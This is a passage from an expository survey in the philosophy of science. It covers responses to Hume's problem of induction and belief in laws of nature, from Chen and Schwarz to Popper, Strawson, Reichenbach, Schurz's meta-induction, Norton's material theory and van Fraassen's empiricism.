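Chen suggests that non-Humeans may even have the advantage. They assume that the fundamental laws are simple, while Humeans assume that a complicated fundamental reality happens to have a simple summary, which he finds harder to believe. However, non-Humeans believe in the same complicated mosaic as well as the laws. Their view makes a simple summary less surprising only if laws constrain events, and Humeans doubt that anyone has explained how laws could do this.

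### One principle or four

In *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, Schwarz agrees that Humeans need a principle of simplicity, but denies that this puts the two sides on a par. For a Humean, "the laws are simple" means that the mosaic has a simple and informative summary. For someone like Chen, who thinks laws are basic facts, it means that those basic facts are simple and informative, which by itself implies nothing about what we will observe. On Schwarz's count, Chen needs four principles:

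- The basic laws are simple and informative.
- Whatever the laws imply about events is true.
- If a law gives an event a certain probability, we should expect the event to that degree.
- The mosaic has a simple and informative summary.

The Humean needs only the last. Schwarz says "three or four" because the principle about probabilities may already cover the one about truth.

The principle about truth raises the inference problem again, but Chen can treat the principle as an axiom about what laws are. The principle about probabilities is harder to avoid. If a basic law gives an atom a one-half chance of decaying within an hour, any sequence of decays is logically compatible with that law, so we need something to connect the chance with our expectations. Schwarz thinks Humeans get this connection without a further principle, because for them a chance is part of a summary of what happens.

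Chen needs the fourth principle because Schwarz objects that simple laws might leave out some of what exists. They might leave out the properties on which melting points depend, and also a non-material "ectoplasma" that behaved without any pattern.

The final version of Chen's paper, from 2025, does not discuss this count, but his *Laws of Physics* suggests a reply. The book says that a world is possible according to a set of laws only if the laws mention the kinds of fundamental objects and properties it contains. Laws that don't mention ectoplasma exclude it. This deals with the example, but it does so by making "these are the laws" a stronger claim. To believe that the laws are simple, we now have to believe that a simple set of laws mentions everything fundamental, which includes much of what the fourth principle was meant to add.

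How much each side has to assume is therefore a better measure of the difference than the number of principles, since anyone can join several assumptions together and call them one. The Humean's single principle is strong, because only a tiny proportion of possible mosaics have a simple summary. It may still not be enough for predictions about gold. Schwarz admits that we have only the beginnings of an explanation of how order at the fundamental level leads to order in everyday things. But non-Humeans have to explain this too, and they also need to connect basic chances with what we should expect, which a preference for simple laws does not do.

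## Responses that change what counts as justification

Chen accepts a preference for simple laws without any deeper justification. Other philosophers have asked whether Hume's argument relies on the wrong kind of justification. On the usual reading of that argument, an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Karl Popper, P. F. Strawson, Hans Reichenbach, Gerhard Schurz and the reliabilists all think that science can be rational without such a chain. They give very different accounts of what makes it rational, and most of these accounts are more useful to someone who wants to make predictions than to someone who wants to believe in laws.

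### Popper on testing

Popper agreed with Hume that observations never support a prediction or a law, but he denied that science needs such support. He thought scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them, which takes only deduction. If a theory implies that the next sample of gold will melt at 1,064 °C, and it melts at 900 °C, the theory is false. If it melts at 1,064 °C, the theory is still a conjecture, and nobody has gained a reason to think it true. Universal laws suit this method because a claim about all gold can fail more tests than a claim about one sample.

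But people also have to act on theories. Someone who sets a furnace for tomorrow must rely on some view of how gold melts, and countless unrefuted theories make conflicting predictions about tomorrow. Popper's advice was to use the theory with the highest degree of corroboration, which measures how well a theory has stood up to severe tests so far. According to *What Shall we do With Verisimilitude?* (2022), he gave the same answer about which theory to prefer in science and which to prefer in practice.

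Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, argued that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory has no basis if Popper is right about induction. If corroboration only describes how a theory performed in past tests, it gives us no reason to rely on the theory tomorrow, and if it does give us a reason, Popper has used induction after all. Popper still held that nothing could be more rational than acting on the best-tested theory, but admitted that we have no good reason to expect this choice to succeed.

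Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a blog post by a follower of Popper, defends him with the example of choosing an aircraft design. The post argues that if we chose a design that conflicted with the best theories of aerodynamics, we could not explain the discrepancy. We keep those theories because they solve problems and have survived criticism. Engineers may also test components in wind tunnels, and they install a black box so that they can criticise the design if something goes wrong.

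This is a fair description of good engineering. But a rival theory, on which air behaves as usual until the first flight and differently after that, has passed every wind-tunnel test that ordinary aerodynamics has passed. Popper's followers can object that nothing explains the sudden change, but this is a reason to board the plane only if theories with unexplained changes are less likely to hold tomorrow, which no past test could have shown.

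Popper also suggested that corroboration indicates verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. *What Shall we do With Verisimilitude?* argues that this does not give a general solution that avoids induction. The truth about gold includes what gold will do tomorrow, so any inference from past tests to closeness to the truth goes beyond those tests. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, thinks Popper's project was bound to fail because science can't do without induction.

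Popper's account therefore allows scientists to propose and test laws, but gives them no reason to believe in laws or predictions. Corroboration also can't show which regularities are laws, since the law about gold and the accidental regularity pass and fail the same tests.

### P. F. Strawson on being reasonable

P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that there is nothing to justify about induction in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who ask for a justification of induction often want it shown to be "really a kind of deduction", which it isn't. When we ask in ordinary life whether a belief about all Fs is reasonable, we want to know whether the believer has seen many Fs in varied circumstances and no exceptions. Strawson held that proportioning our beliefs to such evidence is part of what "being reasonable" means. We can ask whether a particular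 inference is reasonable, just as we can ask whether parking on a certain street is legal, but asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether the whole legal system is legal.

Laurence BonJour objects that we also want to know whether beliefs formed in this way are likely to be true. We can ask whether a legal system is fair, even though it makes no sense to ask whether it is legal. Similarly, we can ask whether following our standards of evidence will lead us to the truth, even if people who follow them count as reasonable by definition. Strawson allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question, but that seems to be the question Hume's sceptic was asking. Counter-inductivists could have their own word for people who expect the opposite of what has usually happened, but the meaning of that word would not make their predictions come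 true.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had doubts similar to Strawson's. If someone said that information about the past could never convince him about the future, Wittgenstein asked what information that person would count as grounds. He thought that inquiry depends on some principles, or "hinges", that need no support from argument. Crispin Wright has developed this into a theory of entitlement, on which we have a right to rely on the uniformity of nature without evidence for it. Like Chen's treatment of simplicity, this theory explains how it could be rational to start from an assumption, but gives no further reason to think that the assumption is true.

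Strawson's argument covers generalisations as well as predictions, because by ordinary standards a chemist who has melted a thousand varied samples of gold may conclude that all gold melts at 1,064 °C. It is less useful for justifying belief in laws, because the meaning of "reasonable" can't settle whether scientific standards also permit her to believe that something beyond the regularity makes it a law. Philosophers of science disagree about that, even though nearly everyone agrees that her evidence is good by ordinary standards.

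### Reliability without proof

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. Suppose a chemist follows the rule "if most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs", and the rule is reliable. Then her belief that most gold melts at 1,064 °C is justified even if she has never thought about Hume. Van Cleve accepts inductive arguments for the reliability of induction because, if the rule is reliable, their conclusion is justified too.

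The reliabilist response depends on supposing that the inductive rule is reliable. A counter-inductivist can suppose the same of her own rule, so the sceptic will ask which rule is reliable, and reliabilists have to use induction to answer.

The theory also gives an awkward result for two chemists who have the same evidence and reason in the same way, in worlds with identical pasts. In one world nature goes on as before, while in the other almost every regularity permanently breaks down tonight. If reliability depends on all the cases where people apply a rule, past and future, the chemist in the first world may be justified today and the other not, though neither could notice any difference. If it depends only on past cases, both are justified, but then being justified is no sign that a prediction will come true.

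Reliabilism could extend to laws, since a method of inferring laws might be reliable too. But a method that predicts well may not find exact laws. Newton's theory gave astronomers excellent predictions of events such as eclipses for two centuries, even though his law of gravitation is not exactly true. A method for telling laws from accidental regularities is even harder to assess, because we have no independent way to check its answers. If it were reliable, a reliabilist would say that our beliefs about lawhood are justified, but we could not use its past successes to argue that it is reliable.

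### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach accepted that Hume's argument is sound and looked for a reason to use induction anyway. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Operating is reasonable even without evidence that it will work.

To apply this to induction, Reichenbach had to say what success would be. He took the aim to be finding limiting frequencies. Let f(n) be the proportion of successes in the first n trials. The sequence has a limiting frequency p if, however small a margin we choose, there is a point after which f(n) always stays within that margin of p. Reichenbach's "straight rule" is to estimate p by the frequency observed so far, f(n), and to revise the estimate as further results come in. His argument has two cases:

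- If there is a limiting frequency, f(n) eventually stays as close to it as we like, by definition. The straight rule gives f(n) as its estimate, so it eventually succeeds.
- If there is no limiting frequency, there is nothing to find, and every rule fails.

So if any method can find a limiting frequency, the straight rule will. The proof doesn't assume that nature is uniform.

Unfortunately, infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. We can add any correction to f(n), provided that the correction shrinks to zero as n grows. We can also make whatever estimates we like for a fixed number of trials before changing to the straight rule. Here are three rules, applied to gold that always melts at 1,064 °C:

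| Rule | Estimate after 1,000 successes | Estimate after 1,000,000 successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| f(n) | 1 | 1 |
| f(n) − 500/n, or 0 if that is higher | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 until trial 1,000,000, then f(n) | 0.1 | 1 |

Each of these rules will find the limiting frequency if there is one. Reichenbach's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 1 to an estimate of 0.1 after a thousand successes, or after any other finite number. He replied that the straight rule is easier to handle and carries the smallest risk. But ease of use does not show that the rule's present estimate is closer to the truth.

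Kevin Kelly and others have tried to narrow the choice by adding aims, such as changing our minds as seldom as possible on the way to the truth. Suppose the question is whether all gold melts at 1,064 °C. If we start by conjecturing that it does, we will change our minds at most once, when an exception turns up. If we start by conjecturing that there is an exception and none appears, we must eventually give up that conjecture, or we could never reach the truth in a world without exceptions. An exception might then turn up, and we would have to change our minds a second time.

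This gives us a reason to conjecture the exact generalisation, which Reichenbach's own argument did not. It is not a reason to think that the generalisation is true, and it depends on which hypotheses we consider. Reichenbach's argument concerns limiting frequencies, and a limiting frequency of 1 is weaker than a law. If every sample melted at 1,064 °C except the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on for ever, the limiting frequency would still be 1, despite infinitely many exceptions. Reichenbach also regarded his estimates as bets rather than beliefs, and compared using induction to casting a net in unexplored waters. Marc Lange points out that the fisherman has nothing to lose, whereas someone who would be badly harmed by wrong predictions might do better to make none.

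The argument has another gap, because some method may perfectly predict a sequence that has no limiting frequency. One example is a sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every digit. A clairvoyant, if one existed, could predict even a sequence with no pattern. Reichenbach answered that induction would reveal the clairvoyant's success, and we could then rely on her. Brian Skyrms noted that this is induction about methods, not events, and that Reichenbach had not shown that it lets us predict as well as the clairvoyant. Schurz set out to show that it does.

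### How meta-induction works

Schurz calls ordinary induction about events "object-induction" and induction about methods "meta-induction". Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, sets out a method that goes as follows:

1. List the prediction methods whose predictions we can find out. They may include rules of induction, scientific theories, guesswork and people who say they can see the future.
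2. In each round, every method gives a number from 0 to 1 as its prediction of the next event. When the event occurs, the method scores 1 minus its error.
3. Give each method a weight of e^(ηS), where S is its total score so far, e is about 2.718, and η is a positive number that controls how strongly we react to differences in score. Divide by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1.
4. Predict the weighted average of all the methods' predictions.

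Copying whichever method has done best so far can fail, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Suppose one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and each event is the opposite of what the current leader predicts. Someone who copies the leader is wrong every time, though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Averaging the methods' predictions protects us from this, provided that the error of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the individual errors. This condition holds if we measure error as the distance between the prediction and the result.

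For a small example, let 1 mean that a sample melts at 1,064 °C and 0 that it doesn't. A hundred samples have all melted at that temperature, and η is 0.1. We have three methods, which are Laplace's rule of succession, a rule that always predicts 0.5, and a counter-inductive rule that predicts 1 minus whatever Laplace's rule gives:

| Method | Score | Weight | Next prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
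| Laplace's rule | 95.8 | 99.0% | 0.990 |
| Always 0.5 | 50.0 | 1.0% | 0.500 |
| Counter-induction | 4.2 | 0.01% | 0.010 |
| Meta-induction | | | 0.985 |

Meta-induction follows Laplace's rule almost completely here. If counter-induction had been successful instead, it would have followed counter-induction.

### The guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that this weighted average can't fall far behind the best method on the list. With m methods, n rounds and a fixed η, its total score falls short of the best method's by at most

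(ln m)/η + ηn/8,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is small when η is large, because we then abandon bad methods quickly. The second is small when η is small, because we then overreact less to short runs of luck. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln m / n), which makes the two terms equal. Dividing the total by n gives the greatest possible shortfall per round:

√(ln m / 2n)

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, each term is about 17, and the shortfall is at most 34 points in total, or 0.034 per round. Choosing η this way requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Schurz's version adjusts η as the rounds go by, but has a weaker bound of 1.77 × √(ln m / n), or about 0.085 in the same case. Both bounds approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

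The proof makes no assumptions about the events, which can be orderly, random or chosen by a demon to mislead us. It improves on Reichenbach's argument by covering clairvoyants and giving a guarantee for a finite number of rounds. But the proof only compares methods with each other. If the best of the ten methods averages 0.5 per round, the tuned version of meta-induction might average as little as 0.466.

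The guarantee also applies to the whole series of predictions, not to any single one. If we followed meta-induction in 999 of 1,000 rounds and made a wild guess in the other, we would add at most 0.001 to the average shortfall. Justifying a particular prediction requires a stricter standard. Sterkenburg suggests that we could look for the strategy with the smallest possible worst-case shortfall and treat its predictions as fully justified.

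### From past success to induction

The theorem concerns meta-induction, while scientists and everyone else use object-induction. Schurz connects the two by observing that in many fields some inductive method has clearly done better than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not happened in any field. Meta-induction therefore favours object-induction at present. Schurz thinks this argument avoids Hume's circle because it uses the past success of induction only as input to a method justified by mathematics.

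Sterkenburg thinks this may come closer to a justification of induction than any earlier argument, but finds the second step weaker than it looks. Meta-induction can give one method the most weight and still make a very different prediction. Suppose object-induction has 20% of the weight, and eighty other methods have 1% each and all make the opposite prediction. Object-induction has the most weight of any method, but meta-induction's prediction is much closer to that of the others. To avoid this, we need the stronger claim that object-induction has been so successful that it has nearly all the weight. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz replies to a related objection from Leah Henderson. He accepts that the approximation she discusses is too strong to be plausible, but maintains that a much weaker one is enough.

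Sterkenburg's other main criticism is that the argument justifies following object-induction only for now. If object-induction began to fail tomorrow, meta-induction would gradually lead us to other methods. So we have a reason to make today's prediction inductively, but not to adopt induction as a permanent policy. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) adds that the argument needs a guarantee that still holds when people invent new methods. Schurz has extended the theorem to some cases where the list of methods grows.

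Another question is how we know the methods' records. According to Schurz, Pitts (2023) objects in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* that people usually dismiss clairvoyance because it conflicts with science, which relies on object-induction. Schurz answers that meta-inductivists dismiss it only because of its poor record. This answer is good where everyone agrees about the record, but it will not persuade people who believe that clairvoyants have often succeeded.

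### Methods with the same record

The most serious recent objection is a version of Goodman's riddle. In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) accepts Schurz's theorem but considers methods whose predictions match those of object-induction up to the present and differ later, one in the next round, another in the round after that, and so on. These methods all have the same record as object-induction, so meta-induction gives them all the same weight. Bakshi concludes that Schurz has not justified object-induction even for now.

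The effect appears if we add a fourth method to the gold example, one that follows Laplace's rule for the first hundred samples and the counter-inductive rule after that. Its score is also 95.8, and including it lowers the meta-inductive prediction for the next sample from 0.985 to 0.5. With nine such methods, the prediction falls to about 0.11. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only how meta-induction will do compared with the methods on the list.

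Schurz would leave such methods off the list because they are needlessly complex. Bakshi replies that this assumes complex methods will not be the successful ones, which is an inductive assumption, and the argument was supposed to need none. Schurz can say that people can consider only finitely many methods, so they have to leave some out. But in this example, which ones they leave out determines the prediction.

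Sterkenburg's account of the mathematics helps explain why. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and set η to 1, the weights equal the posterior probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives to methods with equal priors. Leaving a method off the list then amounts to giving it a prior of zero. With these settings, meta-induction is also a Bayesian method, and the preference for ordinary rules over Goodman's comes from which methods are on the list, as it came from the priors in the earlier Bayesian case.

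### From the next event to all events

Meta-induction, as described so far, predicts one event at a time. Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, argues that Schurz's argument does not justify assuming that our environment is friendly to induction. In reply, Schurz (2024) accepts that the justification depends on present evidence, but says that this is equally true of any scientific theory. To reach generalisations, he requires the methods to predict events much further ahead as well as the next one.

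We can't wait ten thousand years to check long-range predictions, so Schurz lets the methods "predict" events that have already happened, as long as nobody used knowledge of those events to design the methods. Climate scientists, for example, can test long-range methods on past ice ages. He then asks whether the weighted prediction is *exchangeable*, meaning that it depends on the number of past successes and not on their order. After two successes and a failure, the probability of another success should be the same whichever of the three came last, and whether the new case is the fourth or the seventh.

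The list must also include methods that would do well if the probabilities changed. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 now and will have one of 0.9 in fifty rounds. A rule that always gives the event a high probability will do badly at short range and well at long range, so meta-induction will make different predictions for the near and distant future, and exchangeability will fail. If exchangeability holds in many different tests, Schurz thinks we may believe that the events follow a stable probability. We have to act on some expectations, and he argues that our beliefs should match the expectations it is best to act on.

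This lets Schurz justify more than predictions about the next event, but he does not think it can justify belief in laws. Meta-induction can justify what he calls weak generalisations, which cover only periods over which we can test predictions. "All ravens are black" is a weak generalisation if biologists mean it to hold for the next thousand years or so. Goodman's methods are still a problem, because a method that departs from the others only in the future will have passed every test on past events.

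The strong generalisation "All salt dissolves in water", meant as a law for all time, has no better record than the same claim limited to the testable period. We could prefer it for its simplicity, but Schurz regards that as a matter of convenience, not evidence that it is true. His argument from action does not justify belief in it either, because someone who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's path must rely on the prediction but need not believe in gravitational forces. To justify belief in a strict law, Schurz says, we must infer that a physical necessity explains the regularity. That is an inference to the best explanation (IBE), which he considers harder to justify than induction.

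## Induction without general rules and science without laws

John Norton and Bas van Fraassen both reject the usual question of which rule of inference could justify belief in laws. Norton thinks there are no general rules of inductive or explanatory inference, and van Fraassen thinks science can do without belief in laws.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

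- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

The two inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first after measuring a few samples, while the second is very weak. John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for one generalisation when thousands are not enough for another. He wrote that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

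Norton's answer comes from chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, so the melting point of one wax is a poor guide to another's. He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

Norton, whose slogan is "All induction is local", calls a fact that licenses an induction its material postulate. Formal theories hold that good inductions fit a template, such as "some As are Bs, so all As are Bs". A defender of the template could add that the As must be uniform, but only in the relevant respect, since samples of bismuth differ in shape and location. Norton thinks we can't say which respect that is without mentioning facts about bismuth, unless "uniform" just means "suitable for induction".

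This fits the history of chemistry. Before Lavoisier, chemists found it hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Once they could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could generalise from very little evidence. Marie Curie inferred what all crystals of radium chloride would be like from the one sample she had prepared, relying on what others had discovered about crystals. The theory also bears on Hume's question about why a hundred similar cases persuade us more than one. If we already know that gold is an element, one carefully melted sample may be almost as good evidence of its melting point as a thousand.

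### Does Hume's problem disappear?

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), Norton treats the problem of induction as a problem about universal rules. We can't use a rule to justify itself, and if we use a second rule, we need a third to justify the second. For example, we might defend enumerative induction by inference to the best explanation (IBE), and then defend IBE by saying it has passed severe tests, but we would soon run out of rules. Since the material theory has no universal rules, Norton says the problem can't be stated within it.

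But a similar problem arises for facts. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, so some other fact must license that induction, and so on. Norton accepts that there is a regress but thinks it is harmless, because following it only takes us through the reasons scientists already have for their beliefs.

Norton's main example is the conservation of energy, which justifies the conclusion that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Hermann Helmholtz set out the evidence for conservation in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63. He went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found that whenever one capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. Each of these findings rested on earlier experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Norton remarks that this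 reads like the dull opening chapter of a science textbook, and he wants it to, because no step in it is mysterious.

John Worrall and Tom Kelly asked in 2010 how such a process could have started. Kelly imagines the moment just before anyone first gained inductive knowledge. People at that point know only what they have observed and what follows from it. To learn more by induction, they must already know a fact that licenses the inference, and nothing they know seems general enough.

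### Arches and scaffolding

Norton answers that scientists can start by assuming the fact they need. They must then find independent support for it or withdraw their conclusion. In a summary of his book, Norton (2025) compares this to building an arch. Builders hold the stones up with scaffolding until the arch is complete, and then the stones support each other.

Ancient astronomers could not measure the distances to the planets directly. Ptolemy's followers worked them out by assuming that the spheres carrying the planets were packed as closely as possible, but nobody found independent support for this. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets go round the sun also gave their distances, and the success of Newton's mechanics later supported it.

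Norton thinks that in a mature science, support runs in both directions. For example, archaeologists check historical dates by radiocarbon dating, and calibrate radiocarbon dating using objects whose dates they know from history. He argues that the objection about getting started wrongly assumes a hierarchy, in which each induction must be justified by something more general than its conclusion. He accepts that his network contains circles, but says a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves something undetermined.

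Goodman's riddle suggests that the network leaves something undetermined. Suppose we replace every generalisation in physics and chemistry with one that agrees with it until 2100 and differs afterwards, choosing replacements that fit together. If facts license inductions, the altered facts would license the altered inductions, so the altered network would support itself as well as ours does. It would also fit every observation made so far.

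Norton argues that competition between networks is unstable, because evidence for one strengthens it and weakens its rival. But no observation before 2100 could favour either of these networks. He also says that if evidence could never settle a question, the answer is probably a convention, like a choice of units. The melting point of gold in 2101 is not a convention, and evidence will settle it, but not in time to help us predict it.

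Norton could reply that only facts license inductions, so the altered network licenses none if it is false. In 2003 he wrote that material postulates justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. Weintraub objects that if we believed bismuth was not an element, we would not be justified in generalising about its melting point, even if it is an element. Norton answers that the fault would then be in our beliefs, and that his theory is only about which propositions support which.

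This defends his theory of support, but it leaves part of Hume's question unanswered. A licence we cannot recognise does not give *us* a reason to expect anything. Job de Grefte has argued that the theory leads to externalism, the family of views that includes reliabilism. In replies to critics of his book, Norton (2025) declines to take a position on this because he finds the framework of beliefs and mental processes too vague.

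### Explanation as a label

Norton treats IBE in the same way as enumerative induction. *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter of his *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), looks at cases where scientists seem to have used it. In one, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found noise in their radio antenna in 1964 that turned out to be heat radiation from space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Big Bang cosmology explained it as radiation left over from a hot early universe, and the rival steady-state theory had no explanation as good.

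Norton hoped that such cases would show what it is about a good explanation that makes it a guide to truth, but he could not find anything. Instead, he found two steps:

- Scientists prefer one theory to another because the evidence contradicts the other, or because the other needs an extra assumption that nothing supports. He calls such an assumption an evidential debt.
- They then commit themselves to the preferred theory, on the presumption that no other theory would do better. This is hard to justify, as van Fraassen's objection about the best of a bad lot suggests.

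Neither step requires a special notion of explanation, and Norton points out that philosophers have not agreed on one. He thinks everyday examples make IBE look more powerful than it is. We infer at once that a person made the bootprints in fresh snow, but only because there is no credible alternative.

If Norton is right, believers in laws can't rely on explanation alone. They have to show that evidence counts against the hypothesis "all gold melts at 1,064 °C, but by accident", or that this hypothesis needs larger unsupported assumptions than theirs. No melted sample contradicts it. It assumes an enormous coincidence, while believers in laws assume a law that nobody can observe, and Norton's account does not tell us how to compare these assumptions.

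### What licenses a fundamental law?

Chemists can support their generalisation about bismuth with facts about elements, and quantum theory explains why elements behave as they do. The most basic laws have no deeper theory to license them. Norton thinks the licence need not come from anything deeper, and Newton's argument for his law of gravitation shows how this can work.

Suppose the sun attracts each planet with a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them. Newton showed that for a nearly circular orbit, the line joining the orbit's nearest and farthest points from the sun stays fixed only if n is 2. If n were 2.1, this line would turn by almost 20 degrees each orbit. Astronomers had found that it hardly moves, so n must be 2, or extremely close to it.

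Given Newton's laws of motion and the assumption about the form of the force, the inference is deductive. We take the inductive risk when we accept those assumptions. Norton sees this as progress, because physicists can look for evidence about a particular assumption more easily than they can assess a general rule of induction. But the laws of motion are as general as the law they help to establish.

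Julien Tricard objects that our experience is finite while some scientific claims have infinite scope, so local facts alone can't support them. He suggests adding a metaphysical principle. Norton replies that a provisional hypothesis of infinite scope can serve the same purpose, and that scientists later support it with other propositions. For example, Einstein's discovery that mass and energy are equivalent made evidence that either is conserved into evidence that both are.

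But the other propositions of infinite scope also began as provisional hypotheses. Their connections give us a reason not to doubt one while keeping the rest. They give us much less reason to believe that they all hold in places and times nobody has examined.

Another difficulty is that Norton requires licensing facts to be true. Alexander Jackson objects that eighteenth-century astronomers would then have had no licence for predictions based on Newton's laws, which are not exactly true. Norton answers that general relativity gives the same results where gravity is weak. This defends the predictions, but not the belief that Newton's law of gravitation holds exactly and everywhere, which was well supported but false.

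The theory also doesn't require material postulates to be laws. In the earlier example of the urn with marbles of one colour, the friend's decision licenses the induction. We can therefore accept everything Norton says about induction without deciding whether there are laws.

### Rationality as permission

Van Fraassen argues that every account of laws fails, partly because of the inference problem, and adopts what Armstrong called the "truly eccentric view" that there are regularities in the world but no laws. In his synopsis of *Laws and Symmetry*, he calls the concept of a law "vestigial", a leftover from the time of Descartes and Newton. Physicists still use the word, but he thinks they now argue from symmetries, such as the fact that an experiment turns out the same wherever we do it.

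Van Fraassen combines this with a permissive idea of rationality. He borrows a contrast from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes between Prussian law, which forbids whatever it does not permit, and English law, which permits whatever it does not forbid. On the Prussian model, it is rational to believe only what reason compels us to believe. He prefers the English model, on which we may believe anything that reason does not compel us to disbelieve.

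Our degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability, but we don't need an ampliative rule for changing them. Van Fraassen thinks committing to such a rule in advance makes us incoherent, as in the Dutch book against the explanatory bonus. We may still go beyond the evidence without having committed to any rule, for example by embracing a bold new theory. Van Fraassen follows William James, who said that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that how we balance these aims is partly up to us.

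Van Fraassen distinguishes four sceptical claims to show where he differs from the sceptic and from an orthodox Bayesian, who changes opinions only by Bayes' theorem:

| Sceptical claim | Orthodox Bayesian | Van Fraassen |
|---|---|---|
| Our existing opinions have no independent justification | Agrees | Agrees |
| It is irrational to keep opinions without one | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Going beyond the evidence and our existing opinions has no independent justification | Agrees | Agrees |
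| It is irrational to go beyond them without one | Agrees | Disagrees |

### Observable but unobserved

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning ones that are true about everything observable. To accept a theory, a scientist need only believe that it is empirically adequate. She can work with a theory of atoms without believing that atoms exist or that the theory's equations express laws.

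If we can do science without believing in laws of nature, we don't have to justify a step from evidence to laws. Van Fraassen shows how someone can learn from evidence while having no opinion about laws. He represents this agnosticism with a range of probabilities, because a low probability would express doubt.

In the earlier calculation, ten samples raised the probability of "all gold melts at 1,064 °C" from 0.2 to 0.996. These figures are upper limits on the probability that this generalization is a law, so a complete agnostic about laws starts with a range from 0 to 0.2 for that claim and ends with a range from 0 to 0.996. She becomes almost certain that all gold melts at this temperature without forming any opinion about whether a law is responsible.

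But much that is observable will never be observed. A lump of gold that nobody ever melts is observable, and so is sample 1,001 before anyone heats it. An empirically adequate theory has to be right about both, so believing a theory is empirically adequate goes far beyond the evidence, even if the evidence includes every observation people will ever make. Hume's problem still applies to this belief. Van Fraassen offers no argument that unobserved gold will behave as expected. He says we already have such expectations, and that it is rational to keep them and revise them as we learn more.

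### The charge of scepticism

Armstrong, a realist about laws, complained that the Bayesian position van Fraassen had put to him was "Humean scepticism all over again", with the probability calculus added to deductive logic. He thought that a philosophy that clashes with basic common sense is probably wrong, and it is common sense that we have good reason to expect gold to melt tomorrow as it did today.

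Van Fraassen answers that he is not a sceptic, because he does not call such expectations irrational. But a realist can object that he permits too much. If it is merely rationally permissible to expect gold to melt at 1,064 °C tomorrow, it also seems permissible for someone with coherent but unusual opinions to expect it to melt at 900 °C. We want to say that her expectation is worse than ours, not just different.

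He replies, first, that opinions can be right or wrong about the world. A forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, is right if it rains on 70% of those days. Second, he replies that we can call an opinion reckless or foolish, as we might someone's choice of career, even if it breaks no rule of logic.

But we can apply the test of the forecaster only after the weather has come, and it is hard to see what makes the prediction about gold reckless except that it is likely to fail. Hume asked us to justify that judgement. Lipton, discussing van Fraassen's later book *The Empirical Stance*, thought the new epistemology important but difficult to articulate.

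Realists can also ask why we may go beyond the evidence about unobserved gold but not go a little further and believe in laws. Van Fraassen concedes that believing in laws is not in itself irrational. But he thinks believers have given others no good reason to share their belief, because their accounts of laws fail and their explanations are empty. By his standards, Armstrong may go on believing in laws as long as he does not claim that science or reason requires it.
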